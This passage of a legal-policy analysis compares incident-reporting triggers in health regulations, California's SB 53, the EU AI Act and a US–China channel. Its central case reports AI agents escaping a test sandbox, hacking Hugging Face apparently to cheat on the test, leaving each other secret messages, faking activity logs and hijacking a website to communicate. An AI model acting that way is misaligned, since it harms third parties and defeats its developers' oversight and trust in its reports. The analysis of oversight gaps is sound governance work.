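States amended the Regulations in 2024, and for most of them the changes took effect in September 2025. Annex 2 now mentions "clusters of cases of severe acute respiratory disease of unknown or novel cause" as events that officials must always assess with the four questions. This makes the standard a little more like a rule, but only for the procedure, since a notice is still due only if at least two answers are yes. Two other changes replace "may" with "should". States should now consult WHO when they have too little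 information to answer the questions, and WHO should share what it knows when a state refuses its help and the danger justifies sharing.

The amendments also create a higher level of alert, the "pandemic emergency". The Director-General can declare one only for a communicable disease that needs a rapid international response across all parts of government. The disease must also be spreading widely, overwhelming health systems and disrupting societies or economies, or be at high risk of doing so. States don't have to apply this test when they decide whether to notify. The Regulations therefore set a low threshold for notifying WHO of an event and a much higher one for issuing a global alert, which limits the damage from needless notices. They also bar WHO from making most notified information generally available to other states until the event meets certain conditions, such as confirmed international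 spread.

### Why the list survived

States replaced a list with a standard because new diseases kept appearing, which fits Kaplow's argument for using standards when events are rare and varied. But they also kept a list of four diseases, including smallpox, which no longer occurs in nature and wouldn't be listed on frequency alone. Listing it makes sense because a single case could be catastrophic and because the entry was easy to write, since doctors already knew what smallpox was and every government already feared it. Rarity is therefore a reason to avoid rules mainly when drafters would have to imagine the event first.

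The SARS entry shows the limits of adding each unexpected disease to the list after it emerges. The entry didn't cover COVID-19, a different disease caused by a related virus 17 years later, but the general clause did. The new words about respiratory clusters might have covered both diseases, but they describe a kind of emergency that states have already seen twice, and the next one may come from contaminated food or a laboratory accident.

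The health case is therefore good evidence that states will accept a standard for rare emergencies, and that officials acting in good faith can use it to catch most of the events that matter. It is much weaker evidence that a standard works without an outside body to question governments that fail to report, because states introduced Annex 2 and WHO's new powers together. WHO can question a government only after it hears of an outbreak from a doctor, a newspaper or a traveller who falls ill abroad.

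## California's list of reportable AI incidents and the Hugging Face breach

The nuclear and health duties bind governments. California was the first American state to put a similar duty on AI developers, through its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect on 1 January 2026. A developer must report every "critical safety incident" involving its frontier models to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. That office may pass the report to the federal government, but the statute lists no foreign recipients.

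### The four entries

The trigger is a closed list, as the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) shows. (AGORA is an online archive of AI laws. The short names in the table are not in the statute.)

| Incident | What must have happened | Form |
|---|---|---|
| Theft or tampering | Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or copies them without permission, and death or bodily injury results | Rule |
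| Catastrophe | A "catastrophic risk" comes about and causes harm | Mostly a rule |
| Loss of control | The developer loses control of a frontier model, which causes death or bodily injury | Rule for the injury, standard for "loss of control" |
| Deception | A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to produce this behaviour, in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk" | Standard |

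A frontier model is a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that such a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, acting without meaningful human oversight to commit a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft, or evading the control of its developer or user.

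Only the deception entry applies before anyone suffers harm. The sample treaty required a warning whenever anyone stole a frontier model's weights, but under SB 53 a developer would not have to report the same theft until someone was hurt. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, object that if developers report only disasters, the government will learn little it didn't already know.

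A developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. This shorter deadline applies only to events that already count as critical safety incidents. Suppose a developer loses control of a model that is about to switch off a hospital's ventilators. Read literally, the statute doesn't count this as a reportable loss of control until a patient is injured, so the 24-hour deadline doesn't apply before then unless the event also fits the list's entry on deception.

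The report can be very brief. It must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, and a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and indicate whether the developer was using the model internally.

### The breach

In July 2026 OpenAI was running an internal test of how well its models could hack. For the test, it had switched off the safeguards its public products use to block dangerous hacking, and had confined the agents to an environment without internet access. The agents reached the internet anyway and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models and data, apparently to find information that would help them cheat on the test. Nobody had told them to attack the company. Journalists call such an incident a breakout, and item (c) of the sample treaty would cover it.

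The agents took about 17,600 hacking actions between 9 and 13 July, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's background paper for state legislators, *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026). METR, a research organisation that OpenAI allowed to investigate, found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a shared message board and 700 had joined the attack, the San Francisco news site Mission Local reported.

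Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it without OpenAI's help, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. As after Chernobyl, the first alarm came from an affected party. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI said five days later that its own agents were responsible. OpenAI maintains that it learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, which opened a lawsuit against the company in November.

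The breach injured nobody and did nothing close to $1 billion of damage, which rules out every entry except deception.

### Applying the deception entry

Arnold and Llerena divide this entry into three conditions and doubt that the breach meets them all. One condition is that the model used "deceptive techniques" against its developer. The agents got around OpenAI's restrictions and tried to pass its test with stolen information, which might count. But the statute doesn't define the phrase, and if deception requires intent to mislead, somebody has to decide what an AI agent intends. The agents may just have been using every available means to finish their task. When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, the public didn't know whether the agents had tried to hide anything. METR later found that the agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their activity logs. Faking logs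 is much better evidence of deception than getting around restrictions, so this condition now looks easier to meet.

The behaviour must also have occurred outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". KQED reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exclusion more narrowly. OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking in a closed environment, and as far as they know, it wasn't testing whether its agents would deceive OpenAI or attack a real company. The wording supports their reading, since "this behavior" refers to deceiving the developer, not to hacking. A broad exclusion would also exempt most breakouts from the law, because they happen during tests.

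The remaining condition, that the behaviour "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk", is the hardest to satisfy. The breach arguably did so, because the agents carried out a cyberattack without human oversight and evaded their developer's control, and the statute's definition of catastrophic risk includes both kinds of conduct. But that definition also requires a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, and breaking into another company's systems for help with a test is far from either. Arnold and Llerena add that most improvements in a model's abilities increase the possible consequences of its actions, so greater hacking skill can't be enough by itself.

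The word "increased" is also unclear because the statute doesn't include a baseline. If the baseline is what the developer already believed, a company that had rated its model extremely dangerous could argue that the breach showed nothing new, while a company that had thought its model harmless would have to report the same event.

The Californian test requires all three conditions to hold, whereas Annex 2 of the health regulations requires a notice if the answer to any two of its four questions is yes. If each condition or question independently had an even chance of a yes, the health test would produce a notice 69% of the time and the Californian test 12.5% of the time. An unknown cause also makes an outbreak "unusual", which counts towards notifying WHO, whereas a developer that doesn't yet understand why its agents misbehaved has a reason not to report. Arnold and Llerena think this is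 backwards, since the government wants reports so that it can find such things out.

METR's findings on the faked logs came out in late August, though OpenAI may have known about the logs earlier. The 15 days would have ended on 5 August even if they had started only on 21 July, when OpenAI acknowledged its role. If a developer can say it hasn't "discovered" a critical safety incident until it has established every condition, the deadline depends on how quickly it investigates itself.

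The entry on deception is also easy to overlook. The legislators' background paper described reportable incidents as those that cause death, bodily injury or more than $1 billion of damage, and did not mention deception.

### What the state, the senator and OpenAI said

Two State Assembly committees held a hearing on 10 August (transcript in CalMatters, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*, 2026). Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, said that the OpenAI incident did not meet the threshold for a report, but didn't say which condition it had failed to meet. He acknowledged that the public knew about this breach, and about similar incidents at Anthropic and Meta, only because the companies had chosen to disclose them. He said his office was still evaluating the thresholds and would work with the legislature if they needed to change.

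An OpenAI representative told the hearing that he couldn't give a "categorical legal or policy classification" of the breach until the company had finished investigating. If the 15 days ran from OpenAI's own announcement, the deadline for any report had passed five days earlier. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, thought the law left "gaping holes" in what the state could find out. She slightly overstated the problem by describing loss of control as reportable only if it threatened 50 people or $1 billion of damage, when a single injury is enough. But nobody was injured in the breach, so the mistake doesn't weaken her criticism.

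The office that would have received the report agreed that OpenAI didn't owe one, so this was not the kind of withheld notice that worried the drafters of the nuclear and health treaties.

The office later defended the threshold, telling Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is reasonable for attacks by criminals, who target AI companies constantly, as they do other companies. An emergency office has no use for a report of each attempt. But a trigger could include breakouts without including those attacks, because in a breakout the intruder is the company's own model. According to the Attorney General's complaint, OpenAI admitted that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Even if all 80 had happened within one year and required reports, the office would have received about three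 a fortnight from the company.

Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told KQED in July that he still considered it a strong law but that more work remained. By September he was comparing it unfavourably with SB 1047, his earlier, broader bill, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. He told Mission Local he believed SB 1047 would have covered the breach because there were "multiple state pathways" to trigger it. Wiener was running for Congress and had an interest in being proved right. Newsom's spokesperson replied that SB 53 was "designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs".

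OpenAI also asked for a change. It had opposed SB 1047 and did not support SB 53 until Newsom had signed it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. On 21 August it proposed requiring developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. This describes the Hugging Face breach quite closely, and the word "could" would also cover failed attempts.

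*OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes Darren Kimura, a software executive who thinks the cost of such requirements could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors, though he also thinks the safeguards may be necessary. His objection applies much more strongly to monitoring than to reporting, because OpenAI said its new safeguards required substantial engineering work and delayed research, whereas a report to the state takes up a page or so. But a duty to report achieves little without monitoring, since the 15-day deadline starts only when the developer discovers an incident. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the American advocacy group ARI, had already pointed out that the state has no systematic way to check compliance and must rely on the press, whistleblowers and its own suspicions.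 Hugging Face happened to notice the intruders, but a smaller company might not have.

The legislature did not adopt OpenAI's proposal before its session ended. It did approve a bill on independent assessments of AI risks, SB 813, according to MLex's *California legislature approves bill to assess AI safety risks* (2026), but that bill doesn't deal with the reporting trigger. On 30 November Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, still described the definition of a critical safety incident as narrow and wrote that no breakout had clearly met it. (OpenAI did report the breach to the European Union's AI Office, under a different law.)

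### Was it the form or the content?

The breach looks like the unlisted event that Kaplow's argument predicts. Legislators settled on a closed list in September 2025, and ten months later something important happened that the list probably didn't cover. A general clause might have covered it. But so would a list with one more entry, and some general clauses would have missed it, as these invented triggers show:

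| | Narrow content | Broad content |
|---|---|---|
| **Rule** | Report any incident in which a model kills more than 50 people. *Misses the breach.* | Report any unauthorised entry by a model into a third party's system. *Catches it.* |
| **Standard** | Report any incident that shows a grave danger of catastrophe. *Probably misses it.* | Report any serious or unexpected failure to control a model. *Catches it.* |

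The breach falls under both broad triggers but probably under neither narrow one. The fault therefore lies mainly in how much the legislators chose to cover, and they could have made the same choice with either a rule or a standard. The words most likely to have excluded the breach, "materially increased catastrophic risk", are a standard. If SB 53 had consisted only of a duty to report any incident meeting that description, Snow could have given the same answer on 10 August.

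A rule written in August to cover an event in July has the benefit of hindsight, so the comparison is fair only if the drafters could have thought of that rule in 2025. The evidence suggests that they could. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis from that September, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), discusses models that carry out cyberattacks and models that try to evade human oversight. It also lists the amendments that had narrowed the bill to meet its opponents' concerns, including one that limited certain categories of critical safety incident to "those that actually result in harm". The analysis doesn't name the categories, but they are presumably theft and loss of control, which now require death or bodily injury.

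So the legislators probably considered and then dropped a duty to report a loss of control that hurt nobody. Kaplow's argument about rare events doesn't explain why somebody would specify an event and then remove it. The omission of nuclear weapons from the 1986 convention is a closer parallel, because its drafters, too, deliberately left something out to get an agreement.

Lists may be easier to bargain down than general phrases. An industry lobbyist can see what each entry will cost companies and ask for its removal, while a phrase like "serious failure" gives her fewer specifics to object to. But she can also ask to replace "serious" with "catastrophic", and the deception entry shows how effective that kind of change can be. SB 53 contains both kinds of narrowing, so we can't tell from it which is easier to obtain.

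Breakouts may also no longer be rare enough for Kaplow's argument to apply. In the earlier illustration, a rule for one type of event was worth having at five decisions a year. OpenAI alone has lost control of its agents more than 80 times, and if a tenth of those incidents reached outside systems in a year, that would be eight. Breakouts now seem common and similar enough to deserve their own entry. Not every kind of AI emergency does, and the broad rule in the table wouldn't cover a stolen model or a failure of payment systems in four countries. The rule is also somewhat vague, because an agent that copies data from a public website against the site's terms of use may or may not have made an "unauthorised entry".

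A rule based on a compute threshold can also miss incidents that involve models below it. SB 53 requires reports only for models above 10^26 operations and merely encourages developers to report incidents involving other models. An Anthropic official told the August hearing that one of the models in her company's incidents was not a frontier model, and she suggested reconsidering the threshold.

Using a list as the trigger did make the mistake harder to correct, because SB 53 has no quick way to amend the list. The Department of Technology must review the law every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and recommend changes to three definitions: "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". All three concern who must report. The definition of "critical safety incident" is not included, and the department can't make changes itself. An earlier version of the bill would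 have let the Attorney General adjust by regulation which developers the law covered, but legislators removed that power, which would not have applied to the list of incidents either. The law does provide for updates, as the governor's spokesperson said, but not to the list of incidents, which is the part that failed in July.

California's older laws contain broad standards, and the state turned to these after the breach. The first page of the Attorney General's complaint cites the statutes on unfair competition and public nuisance, but not SB 53. The older statutes weren't written with AI agents in mind, so a court will have to decide how they apply to what OpenAI did. If it finds OpenAI liable, general wording will have covered an event that a specialised list missed. But the suit came four months after the breach. A court can use a broad standard to punish a developer for carelessness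 afterwards, and this might make others more careful, but the state couldn't have learned from such a standard in early July that agents were loose on the internet.

An earlier report might have been more useful than one about the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI had noticed irregular activity as early as May, according to Mission Local, and Snow told the hearing that the company had detected similar misbehaviour in the weeks before the attack. Hugging Face had already disclosed the breach publicly by the time SB 53 could have required a report of it. Bauer-Kahan observed that a report with a date and a short statement would have contained less than OpenAI published voluntarily. The gap in the list matters more when the victim doesn't notice an incident and the company doesn't disclose it.

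### The same definition in New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027. They give developers 72 hours to report instead of California's 15 days, but use essentially the same definition of a critical safety incident, according to Fischer and Presta. Arnold and Llerena call the three definitions identical. If the Hugging Face breach happened again in January, a developer could make the same argument in all three states.

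Kaplow remarks that a legislature can save much of the work of writing a rule by copying one from another jurisdiction. Copying makes sense here because the same few companies must comply in every state and would rather learn one definition than three. OpenAI encourages it through a strategy it calls "reverse federalism", in which states adopt compatible laws that eventually become a national standard. Copying also makes the original drafting more valuable, because three states benefit from it.

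But a state that copies another's definition also copies its omissions. Suppose each legislature has a 50% chance of leaving out a given kind of incident. The chance that three legislatures all leave it out is 12.5% if they draft independently, but 50% if two copy the first. Coverage in even one state helps, because a report made there could alert the others. The advantage of separate drafting is probably smaller in practice, because the same companies lobby in every state and would ask for the same exclusions. Separate drafting would also cost about three times as much.

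New York and Illinois did not copy California's law blindly, since they shortened the deadline from 15 days to 72 hours. A deadline is easy to improve because legislators can choose a shorter one without imagining a new kind of event. To improve the definition, they would have had to reopen the argument about which incidents matter, and they copied California's law to save that effort. Correcting the definition now will require amendments in all three states, or one state will have to go first and give up the uniformity that made copying attractive.

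## The European Union's definition of a serious AI incident

OpenAI told the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models, about the Hugging Face breach, although California's officials thought it did not have to report the breach to them. The European Union's AI Act defines reportable incidents more vaguely than California's SB 53, but that may not be why OpenAI notified the AI Office. The Act also covers more models and allows much larger fines, and lawyers disagree about whether OpenAI had to report the breach at all.

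### Four outcomes

Under Article 3(49) of the Act, a serious incident is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly leads to" any of four outcomes:

| Outcome | What somebody still has to decide | Did the Hugging Face breach cause it? |
|---|---|---|
| Death, or serious harm to a person's health | How bad the harm must be | No |
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Which services are critical, and when a disruption is past repair | Probably not, since the company stopped the intrusion |
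| Infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights | Which laws count, and whether anybody broke one | Possibly, if the agents read personal data |
| Serious harm to property or the environment | How much harm is serious, and whether data is property | Doubtful |

The definition is an enumerated trigger, because an event is reportable only if it leads to at least one of the four outcomes. However, every outcome except death includes a standard. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that the Act leaves many of these terms undefined or vague, and that companies have complained about this.

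A list of outcomes can cover causes that nobody foresaw. The failure of payment systems in four countries, which fell outside the sample treaty, might qualify under the EU definition as a disruption of critical infrastructure. But if the banks got payments running again after two days, a lawyer could argue that the disruption was not "irreversible".

The word "indirectly" widens the definition by an uncertain amount. Suppose an AI agent copies passwords from a software company and leaves them on a public website. Three months later, a criminal uses one to shut down a hospital's computers, and a patient dies. The intrusion arguably led to the death, but the agent's developer couldn't have known this when it discovered the intrusion, and it may never find out.

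Until the patient dies, the intrusion has led to none of the four outcomes, so the developer does not have to report it. The EU trigger therefore applies later than the nuclear and health triggers, which both cover potential harm. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) lists as the first aim of reporting an early warning system that lets authorities spot harmful patterns early. The EU trigger serves this aim poorly, because a report made after a death can give early warning only of later incidents.

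Article 73 is one of two articles of the Act that use the definition. It requires providers of high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, to report serious incidents to national authorities. They must generally report within 15 days, but within ten for a death and two for a disruption of critical infrastructure. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), the time runs from when the provider establishes a causal link between its system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The provider may send an incomplete report first and finish it later. The draft guidance also suggests judging harm to property by factors such as how significant the property was and whether the damage is permanent.

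Article 55(1)(c) is the relevant provision for most AI emergencies. It covers providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model whose training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. These providers must report "relevant information about serious incidents" to the AI Office "without undue delay", as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. Article 55 sets no deadline in days.

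### A fifth category

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted for the Commission in 2025, sets specific deadlines. Companies that sign it, including OpenAI and Anthropic, agree to send a first report within two days for disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days for a death, and 15 days for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. They also agree to report serious cybersecurity breaches within five days, such as cyberattacks or the theft of model weights, including by the model itself.

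None of the four outcomes in the Act mentions cybersecurity, so the five-day deadline for cybersecurity breaches in effect adds a fifth category. That category applies earlier than the other four, and earlier than SB 53, because a theft of model weights is a breach as soon as it happens, even if nobody is ever hurt. The Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models also count cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but Fischer and Presta point out that the guidelines aren't binding.

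Guidelines can still work much like a rule, as in Kaplow's example of the ban on "hazardous" releases. A developer that expects the AI Office to follow its own guidelines will report breaches even though Article 3(49) does not list them. But the EU's courts have the final say on what the law means, and a company facing a large fine could argue that the Commission is not allowed to add a fifth outcome to the four in the law. The word "serious" also needs interpreting here, because an agent that takes over an abandoned website has breached somebody's security but may have done very little harm.

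The Commission has also published a template for reports. According to act legal, the Commission says that submitting a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. This makes a vague trigger less of a problem, since a company that doubts whether an incident was serious can report it without conceding that it was. Article 3 of the 1986 nuclear convention similarly lets governments report accidents that they are not required to report.

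### Whether OpenAI had to report

Bastians and Herbosch (2026) say in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Hugging Face breach was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. Fischer and Presta think it remains unclear whether OpenAI had to report the breach, because it arguably led to none of the four outcomes.

The breach could fall within the definition if it exposed personal data. Data protection is a fundamental right in the EU, so an intrusion that exposes the names and addresses of European customers might involve an infringement of obligations that protect this right. The breach affected customers in the EU, according to a Euronews report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). Whether there was an infringement depends on what the agents read and whether somebody failed in a legal duty.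 Fischer and Presta say most of the reported attacks by AI agents exposed no personal data.

If this is the test, reporting depends largely on chance. Two agents could escape in the same way and break into similar companies, yet only one developer would have to report it, because one company's server held customer records and the other's held only code. Both escapes would be equally good evidence of how well the developers control their models. The outcome of an incident is therefore a poor measure of the danger it revealed, though it is a reasonable measure of the harm done.

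The cybersecurity category is a more direct way to classify an AI agent's break-in at another company as a serious incident. The break-in is a cyberattack in the ordinary sense of the word, whatever the server contained. The reference to stolen weights suggests the drafters were thinking mainly of attacks on the developer, but the wording doesn't seem to exclude attacks by the developer's models. A company that relied on this category would be following the Commission's interpretation of the law, which a court might not share.

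### The exemption for research and testing

Article 2(8) of the AI Act exempts research, testing and development that takes place before a model is put on the market. OpenAI's agents escaped during an internal test, so Küsters concludes in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the breach probably falls outside the reporting duty.

Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer at William Fry, agrees that the Act doesn't cover testing. He told Euronews that it would be "a bit of a stretch" to treat an agent's escape as putting it into service, and that the law wasn't written with such escapes in mind. If he is right, the exemption contains what Diver called an error of misspecification. The legislators distinguished between the laboratory and the market, which works for most products because they usually can't leave a laboratory by themselves.

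The Commission has given more than one answer. An unnamed official told Euronews that the Commission won't enforce the Act during testing, but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. Bot Mutiny reports that the Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory. On this view, an escape that harmed only companies without European customers would presumably remain exempt.

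The Commission also told MLex (2026) that it would judge each incident separately, and that a developer's internal use of a model might count as placing it on the market. This second argument could apply much more widely, since developers use their own models every day and it doesn't require a model to escape. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, replied that a case-by-case approach "is not enough for legal certainty". He wants the Commission to explain its interpretation soon, and thinks the Act would need amending if the exemption covered models that can escape by themselves.

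The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, which gives the Commission some help. OpenAI didn't plan a real-world test, but its agents acted on another company's live systems for several days. A lawyer for OpenAI would answer that an accident is not a test. The exemption may also fail because of the two models used in the test. DW quotes OpenAI as saying that one was its recently launched GPT-5.6 Sol and the other "an even more capable pre-release model". The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, a trade association, argues that Sol was a released product available in Europe, so OpenAI had a duty to report serious incidents involving it. If Sol was already on sale when the agents escaped, whether the exemption applies might depend on which model did the hacking.

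The dispute over the testing exemption matters more for future reports than the meaning of "serious" does. Breakouts happen mostly during tests, so a broad exemption would remove most of them from the Act, even if they met a broad definition of "serious". GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a brief from a research organisation that studies AI governance, recommends that reporting laws cover near misses as well as incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. This would address both weaknesses of the EU trigger, which requires an outcome and may exclude testing.

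### An authority that can ask

Kaplow's theory assumes that an authority can decide after the event what a standard required. The EU has such an authority, unlike the parties to the 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents. Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand information from providers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models and fine the providers up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. According to a lawyer quoted by The Next Web, a company can be fined for refusing a request for information or giving misleading answers, even if it broke no other rule.

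The lawyers and the Commission disagree about how far these powers go. Scannell told MLex that the AI Office cannot restrict a model's sale in Europe and that fines are the most it can impose. Four days later, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Office can restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Regnier is right about the text, since Article 93 of the Act lists all three measures. Scannell also said that people might still reach a banned model over the internet, and that objection is harder to answer.

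The Commission first used its new powers in late August, when it sent requests for information to more than 30 AI companies. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that the questions covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models. The security questions included whether developers test models in environments the models can't break out of. OpenAI and Anthropic, whose model had entered three outside organisations during tests, had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient.

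According to *彭博：AI測試駭入外部 歐盟擬正式查兩家* (黃, 2026), Regnier confirmed on 25 November that each company had received and answered two requests. The second request asked how many incidents had occurred, how many had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments.

The Commission had not opened a formal investigation of OpenAI or Anthropic by 6 December, although several news reports refer to an investigation. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) used the word in October, and Fischer and Presta wrote in November that the AI Office had opened one. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing to open one, perhaps that month or in January, but a spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as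 probes loom*). The Commission hasn't found that either company broke the law.

The requests are therefore an early step towards defining "serious", and they may not produce a definition. For that, the AI Office would have to decide whether a developer was required to report a particular incident, and publish its reasons. Bloomberg's sources suggested a different case, in which the breaches would count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The Commission could win that case without clarifying which incidents must be reported. It could also settle with the companies privately, in which case other developers would learn very little.

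Nearly five months after the breach, developers still can't look up whether they would have to report a similar one. They have some hints, such as Regnier's remark that incident reports are "not just a tick-box" and the unnamed official's account of when the Act applies to tests. Kaplow expects an enforcement agency's statements to guide behaviour, but a company's lawyers can't rely much on an anonymous quotation.

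The AI Office is also less independent than the court in Kaplow's examples, because it is part of the Commission, which has to consider relations with the United States. The Next Web reported that President Trump threatened "substantial" tariffs after the Commission fined Google $1 billion in July under another law. If the Commission avoids a dispute over the meaning of "serious" for fear of tariffs, the developers will continue to decide for themselves what it means.

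### Comparing the EU with California

One company was subject to two reporting laws for the same breach and reported it under the one with the vaguer trigger. This is weak evidence that vague wording leads companies to report, because several other explanations are at least as plausible.

Publicity is probably the best of them. Hugging Face had already suspected that the agent came from a leading AI developer, and once OpenAI had publicly admitted responsibility, a report to the AI Office could reveal little more. As an invented example, suppose that writing a report costs €100,000 in staff time and the fine for not writing it is €15 million. Once the public knows about the breach, reporting is worthwhile if the chance of a fine is above 0.7%, so a company would report even if its lawyers were almost certain that it didn't have to. If nobody outside the company knew about the breach, and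 a report might also cost it €10 million in lost reputation, the chance would have to exceed 67%.

The size of the fine also matters, and SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation, far below the EU's maximum. OpenAI knew in July that the AI Office could impose fines from 2 August, about three weeks after the breach. It also had reason to seem cooperative while governments in several countries were deciding how to regulate it. Anthropic also informed EU officials about its own incidents, according to JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies* (2026), though it too had disclosed them publicly.

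OpenAI's record with less famous incidents better shows what the EU trigger achieves without the help of publicity. In May its agents targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, and independent researchers made this public in September. A Commission spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv that OpenAI had filed no incident report a week later (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*). OpenAI said its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it couldn't confirm the researchers' claim that they had tried to exploit a security flaw. Euractiv infers that the company may read "serious incidents" narrowly. If so, this is the misuse of a vague word that supporters of lists predict, although an honest official who believed OpenAI's account might also have decided that no report was due.

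Also in May, thousands of OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German website and used it to send one another messages. Euractiv wrote that OpenAI hadn't reported this either, but The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026) quotes Regnier as saying on 7 September that the Commission had received a report. His statement is the better evidence because he spoke for the Commission. He wouldn't say when the report had arrived, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. The press had revealed the takeover three days before he spoke. If OpenAI reported it only after the press did, its report came about four months after the incident, which is hard to describe as "without undue delay".

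An incident in Australia suggests that a reporting law may make some difference. According to Fischer and Presta, OpenAI discovered that an agent had breached the country's Medicare statistics portal, waited a month to tell the government, and then emailed a general public inbox. The AI Act gives companies a known recipient and a template, which should at least prevent that kind of confusion. A list would provide the same benefit.

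The wording of the two laws doesn't allow a clear comparison. Both define reportable incidents through closed lists that contain standards, and both depend mainly on harm that has already happened. The clearest difference is that the Commission has said it counts cybersecurity breaches, while the California office has said that the breach fell below its threshold. The authorities differ in what they want reported, and either could express its preference as a rule.

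The replies to the AI Office's later request could provide much better evidence. If the Commission knows how many incidents a company had and how many it reported at the time, it can estimate the share of notices withheld, for which the earlier comparison of lists and standards used an invented figure. If a company lists 20 incidents and had reported two, it withheld at most 18 notices, and the AI Office could work out how many of those it was required to send. The count would omit incidents that the company never noticed or chose to hide, though the penalty for misleading answers should discourage hiding them. Regnier declined to make the numbers public.

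## The US–China channel for AI incidents

In September 2026 the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, agreed to set up a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. They don't seem to have published what would trigger a notification. California and the European Union can each fine a company that fails to report an incident, but nobody can fine the United States or China for failing to report one.

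### What the two governments agreed

In May, Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing that their governments would hold talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). After meeting Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told reporters that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security, as Sedensky (2026) reported in *Bessent*. The proposal left out controls on chip exports, and Beijing didn't immediately say whether it accepted, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*.

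On 25 September, at the end of Xi's state visit to Washington, the White House issued a fact sheet announcing a dialogue on "super intelligence (SI)", the Trump administration's name for AI, and "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". China's State Council published its own version the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts. The Chinese version refers to "AI incidents" and puts the next round of talks "in November", while the American version says "by November".

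The White House said that the leaders had chosen "super intelligence" (SI) as the name for the emerging technologies that the arrangement covers, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). SI may mean the same thing as AI, since Trump dislikes the word AI. But because the White House tied the name to emerging technologies, an American official could later argue that an accident with an older, weaker model was an AI incident but not an SI incident.

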